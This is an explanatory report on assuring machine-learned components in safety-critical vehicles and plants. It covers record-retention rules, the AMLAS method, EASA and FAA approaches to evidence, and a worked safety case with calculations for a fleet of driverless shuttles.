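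IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard for industry, predates modern machine learning. Its only direct advice on AI is a recommendation against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Engineers who want to use a learned model in a safety function therefore have to build much of the safety argument themselves.

Nuclear regulators have published advice on AI but few new rules. In 2024, the British, American and Canadian regulators issued joint principles that advise developers to consider how an AI component could fail and what the consequences would be. Existing nuclear rules still apply. In Britain, for example, safety software needs both evidence that its developers worked to a high standard and an examination of the finished product by independent assessors. That examination is hard to carry out on a large neural network, and Adelard wrote its report to help the British regulator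 work out what could replace it.

### How long must companies keep records?

The minimum periods range from six months to more than ten years.

| Rule | What to keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Automatic logs | 6 months |
| AI Act | Technical documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Machinery Regulation | Data on the decisions of self-evolving safety systems | 1 year |
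| Machinery Regulation | Log of safety software versions | 5 years after each upload |
| UN Regulation 155 | Supporting evidence shown to the approval authority | 10 years after production of the vehicle type ends |
| US rule on Chinese and Russian software | Compliance records | 10 years |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security updates | 10 years, or the rest of the support period if longer |

Under European aviation law, the holder of an approval must keep design records available for as long as they are needed to keep the aircraft type safe to fly, rather than for a fixed number of years.

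The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short when the fault is in training data. In the earlier example, engineers took six months to notice the wrong label on a sign. A company that kept logs for only the required time might by then have deleted the ones showing when the model first misread such a sign.

The rules also focus on documents rather than the data itself. Under the AI Act, a developer must describe the origin of its datasets and keep that description for ten years, but it need not keep the images, which engineers would need for retraining. Privacy law can make keeping them difficult, because European companies must delete personal data, such as recognisable faces, once they no longer have a good reason to hold it. A developer that wants to be able to retrain in ten years must therefore justify in advance why it is keeping the images, or blur the faces and check that the blurring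 does not harm the model.

### The three sectors compared

| | Aircraft | Road vehicles | Industrial plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding today | Airworthiness law, with extra conditions for each AI project | UN Regulations 155 and 156; separate rules in China and the US | Machinery Directive; nuclear licensing rules |
| Still to come | NPA 2025-07, a second EASA proposal and ED-324/ARP6983 | UN Regulation 185, probably from the end of January 2027 | Machinery Regulation in January 2027; AI requirements in December 2027 and August 2028 |
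| Data origin | EASA asks for a full trace in individual projects; the FAA puts more weight on the finished model | Voluntary ISO/PAS 8800; Chinese limits on exporting data | A brief description from January 2027, with more detail under the AI requirements |
| Component verification | DO-178C, plus evidence agreed for each learned model | Protected updates, a version register and the RXSWIN | Log of safety software versions from January 2027; bill of materials from December 2027 |
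| Restoration | Archived software in separate places; directives can order a return to an earlier version | Previous version or a safe state after a failed update | Backup and recovery under IEC 62443, where a contract or law requires it |

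## Do the three measures add up to a sound safety argument?

The best way to test the argument is to write it out for one vehicle and look for weak steps. Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless shuttles on fixed town routes, each for ten hours a day. They travel at up to 5 metres per second (18 km/h), in daylight and without snow. A frozen model detects people in camera images. A separate guard, which uses lidar and contains no learned model, brakes for any solid object within 9 metres.

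### A safety case for a driverless shuttle

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps engineers build the part of a safety case that covers a learned model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer reusable patterns of argument and a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages:

1. **Scope.** Engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the model has to help meet.
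2. **Requirements.** They turn these into requirements for the model. The shuttle's brakes take 0.4 seconds to act and then slow it at 2.5 m/s², so it needs 7 metres to stop. If the model first has a clear view of a person at 15 metres, it has 1.6 seconds to find them, or 16 images at ten a second.
3. **Data.** They specify, collect and check the data.
4. **Training.** They train the model and record why they made each choice.
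5. **Verification.** They test the model on data that its developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model and check that the vehicle can cope with its wrong answers.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an AMLAS safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that the whole process yields 34 items of evidence. AMLAS stops at deployment, so the shuttle company has to add its own branch for restoration.

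The top claim might be that, on approved routes and in the stated conditions, a shuttle fails to brake for a person in its path no more than once in 10 million hours. The table shows the three sub-claims. Its last column follows the advice in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), which provides templates for "argument defeaters", reasons a step in the argument might fail.

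| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Data.** The data covers the people and conditions on the routes, and its labels are right | Requirements derived from the operational design domain, provenance records, a second check of sampled labels | Nobody can count the conditions that are missing from the list |
| **Components.** Every shuttle runs the approved model, which meets its requirements | Signed files, comparison of the trained and converted models, tests on unfamiliar routes | The test images may be too alike to support the claimed error rate |
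| **Restoration.** The company can return the fleet to a version without the fault | Offline archive, list of installed versions, timed rehearsals | The older version may have the same fault, and nobody will restore it until someone notices a problem |

Even if the company could answer all three doubts, the top claim would not follow. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence from argument, the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Here that rule is incomplete, because a model can meet its requirements and still occasionally miss a person, and none of the three sub-claims covers what the shuttle does next. The company needs a fourth sub-claim, that the guard will stop the shuttle in time. Without some form of run-time assurance, the three measures can support a claim about the model and its upkeep, but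 not a claim that people in front of the shuttle are safe.

### Should the evidence come from the process or the finished model?

The company also has to decide what kind of evidence to rely on for the model itself, and aviation regulators disagree about this. EASA and the draft joint standard emphasize a controlled development process, while the FAA wants evidence about the model that will be used in flight.

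EASA's case starts from the fact that engineers don't write a learned model's weights. Conventional assurance examines what engineers designed, and the nearest equivalent for a learned model is the training process. Testing can't replace scrutiny of that process because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over a very large input space, as Christensen and colleagues put it in their summary of EASA's guidance. A controlled process can also catch faults that testing would miss, such as a labelling mistake present in both the training and the test data.

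The SAE International and EUROCAE standards committee told an FAA meeting in August 2025 that its objectives control development, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. It presented the cap at level C as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. It also described the standard as performance-based, with system-level requirements guiding performance, data quality and the process.

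The FAA's reasoning appears in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, a set of slides by its chief adviser on AI, Pham (2025). A component's requirements come from the system around it and do not depend on how the developer builds it, so Pham concludes that checking them should not depend on the developer's method either. If a component has to recommend an altitude within certain limits, those limits apply whether it is a neural network or a conventional program. This approach also lets the FAA keep using its existing rules, which require equipment to perform its intended function. In *I'm Here to Learn*, an interview with Adams, Pham described judging AI by minimum performance, like any other engineering component.

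Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. The shuttle examples are invented.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the development data | Detected people are within 0.3 metres of their labelled positions |
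| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | It finds people in daylight; testers also record what it does in snow |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | It misses fewer than 1% of people on new routes |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Testers are 95% confident in that 1% figure |
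| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Darkening an image by 5% does not make a person disappear |
| Data completeness | Whether the development data covers all valid inputs | There are images for every permitted mix of light, rain and distance |

Two of the six, completeness and precision, are partly about the data. Pham told Adams that "nobody knows how to assure that completeness requirement". Precision depends on the data because testers measure it against the labels. The detector trained on KITTI's original labels scored much higher against those labels than against better ones, so an applicant with the original labels would have reported the higher figure in good faith.

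Training records and test results therefore miss different errors. If the conversion to the shuttle's computer damaged the model, only a test of the installed version would reveal it, because the training records would still look perfect. Wrong test labels could go unnoticed in the test results, and only the data records would help anyone trace the problem. The FAA has the better starting point, since passengers depend on the installed model rather than its records. But its measurements are only as good as the data behind them, and an applicant needs much of EASA's process to show that the data is good. The two approaches are also closer than this contrast makes them appear, since EASA asks for evidence of performance and robustness, and the FAA asks about data.

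Neither approach has an agreed route to the highest assurance levels. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA thought that harmonised methods for highly critical learned models might be possible in three to five years.

### How much should the argument trust the model?

Bloomfield and Rushby would rely on the model as little as possible, whichever kind of evidence supports it. They favour a "dependability" perspective, which assumes that the model will sometimes be wrong and surrounds it with layers of simpler components. The alternative, a "trustworthiness" perspective, seeks assurance for the model itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the phrase "the fox guarding the henhouse" to describe relying on adjustments to the model itself.

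Layers can make an impossible test manageable. Testing the shuttle's top claim directly, with 95% confidence, would take 30 million hours without a failure, or more than eight years for the whole fleet. Suppose instead that the model misses a person in the shuttle's path once in 1,000 hours, and that the guard fails in one of every 10,000 such cases:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\ \text{per hour}$$

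Before launch, a company could support the model's figure with about 3,000 hours without a miss, and the guard's with about 30,000 successful trials.

The multiplication works only if the guard is as reliable when the model has failed as it is at other times. Heavy rain can hide a person from a camera and also scatter a lidar's laser pulses. If 1% of the model's misses happen in rain that also makes the guard fail, a dangerous event occurs about once in 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the target rate. The 30,000 trials would not reveal this if the testers ran them in dry weather.

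The opposing view is that the safety argument can rely more on evidence about the model. This view is strongest where engineers can check the model thoroughly. Christensen and colleagues note that Reluplex, which proves properties of small networks, proved ten about early collision-avoidance networks. It would be odd to trust such a network no more than an untested one. Guards also have drawbacks, because a shuttle that brakes for every plastic bag may injure standing passengers. And when a guard needs a learned model to interpret its surroundings, engineers still need evidence about that model.

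Bloomfield and Rushby accept this last point. They describe a spectrum between the two perspectives and say that vehicles will usually need both. For guards that do contain learned models, they suggest using different designs, narrower operating domains and further guards, until the last layer is a conventional component.

The FAA's own research has moved towards layers too. Paul and colleagues, whose work the agency sponsored, built their argument for the hypothetical runway-alignment system on three properties of the finished product:

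- **Intent:** the specification captures what people want the system to do.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the specification describes, in the conditions engineers can foresee.
- **Innocuity:** anything else the system does is harmless enough to accept.

Innocuity was the hardest property to establish. The network could always receive an ordinary image unlike any in its training data and give a wrong answer, and no requirement on the network itself can prevent that. The researchers therefore used three cameras, each with its own perception system, and required the flight management system to announce a failure if all three outputs disagreed for ten cycles in a row. This made an argument about the product depend on components outside the model. The check would still miss cases where two of the three systems made the same mistake.

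The FAA also asks supporters of run-time assurance why a backup that can guarantee safe performance is not the main system. This is easy to answer for the shuttle, because its guard can only brake and so cannot take passengers to the station. It is harder to answer for a backup that has to fly an aircraft to a runway.

### Which delay does more harm?

Suppose a new version of the shuttle's model has a defect that causes one dangerous event per 100,000 hours. The fleet runs for 10,000 hours a day. The company takes five days to detect the defect and another six hours (0.25 days) to restore the previous version, and the shuttles keep running throughout. The expected number of dangerous events is

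$$\frac{10{,}000}{100{,}000} \times (5 + 0.25) = 0.525$$

At the target rate, the fleet would take 525 days to reach that number. Instant restoration would prevent only 0.025 events, whereas detecting the defect in one day instead of five would prevent 0.4.

Restoration still matters. It takes only six hours because the company kept the earlier version. If the company had to spend 30 days training a replacement and left the shuttles running, it should expect three more dangerous events. It could avoid them by parking the fleet as soon as it found the defect. It would then lose passengers and money during a slow restoration, but the defect would not put anyone at risk. The ability to stop the fleet is therefore worth more than a faster download.

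Five days is also optimistic if the company waits for a dangerous event to reveal the defect. Such events would happen once every ten days on average, so the defect would often go unnoticed for more than five days. The company needs milder warning signs, and the guard's braking can provide them. If the guard catches 99% of the extra misses, it brakes about ten more times a day across the fleet.

Whether anyone notices the extra braking depends on how often the guard brakes normally. Suppose it brakes 40 times a day, mostly for bags and branches. The standard deviation from random variation is about six a day, so a day with 50 interventions looks unremarkable. After five days, the total would be about 250 instead of 200, a rise of 3.5 standard deviations, which is hard to dismiss as chance. If reviewers watched the recordings and ruled out three-quarters of the normal cases, the count would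 rise from 10 to 20 a day, and one day would reveal the increase almost as clearly as five days of unreviewed counts. Reviewing the recordings may therefore do more for safety than a faster update system.

Software can also look for unfamiliar inputs. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) combined a traffic-sign model with SafeML, which measures how far new inputs differ from the training data. Their version compares an image's red, green and blue values separately. It treats the model's answer as unreliable if the difference in any colour is so large that it would arise by chance no more than 1% of the time. When that happened, a simulated convoy of vehicles switched to simpler cruise control. With three tests at 1%, up to about 3% of normal images would cause a false alarm.

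This kind of monitor responds at once to fog or a dirty lens, but it would probably not respond to a fault that the model learned from its data. If the training set contained mislabelled images of partly hidden signs, a partly hidden sign on the road would still resemble the training data.

### Faults that defeat all three measures

All three measures depend on the operational design domain. Engineers derive the data requirements from it, choose the tests to cover it, and approve the earlier version for use within it. If the domain is wrong, all three measures can share the same mistake.

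Suppose one route passes a hospital, and the engineers' list of road users includes people walking and cycling but not people in wheelchairs. The training data has no wheelchair users because the requirements didn't include them. The test data has none either, so the model passes its tests, and every signature is valid. When a shuttle fails to recognise a wheelchair user, the company returns to the previous version, whose developers worked from the same list.

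The guard should still brake, because it detects solid objects rather than people. This is a good reason to build a guard on a different principle from the model. But the guard's designers may have used the same document. Suppose the domain lists slopes of up to 3%, taken from an old map, and the hospital has since built a ramp with a 10% slope. On a 3% descent, the shuttle needs 7.7 metres to stop, so braking at 9 metres is enough. On the ramp, gravity cancels much more of the braking, so the shuttle needs 10.3 metres and would still be moving at about 2 metres per second when it reached the wheelchair.

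Aviation's record suggests that mistakes of this kind deserve more attention than they get. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements. They trace the software-related failures to the requirements, or to the analysis of hazards and operating conditions behind them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor, and reinstalling an approved version of the software would not have removed that hazard.

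Conventional aircraft software has so few verification failures because engineers can read it and check it line by line. They cannot check learned models this way, so the comparison is limited, and a shuttle company should expect trouble from both sources.

Shared administration can defeat the measures too. If the company keeps its dataset records, release approvals and archive in one database, a single wrong entry could hide an affected model from a search, let it pass the release check and mark it as the safe version to restore. An attacker with one powerful account could alter the training data, approve the resulting model and delete the older ones. Separate credentials and an offline copy of the records make this harder, but they don't help if the list of road users is wrong.

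To find that kind of mistake, the company needs information that did not come from the list. It could send someone who did not write the domain to watch the route. Seeing 1,500 people near the hospital might take a day, and if one in 500 uses a wheelchair, the observer would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one wheelchair user. The observer would probably notice the ramp as well, but would be much more likely to miss a street parade that happens once a year.
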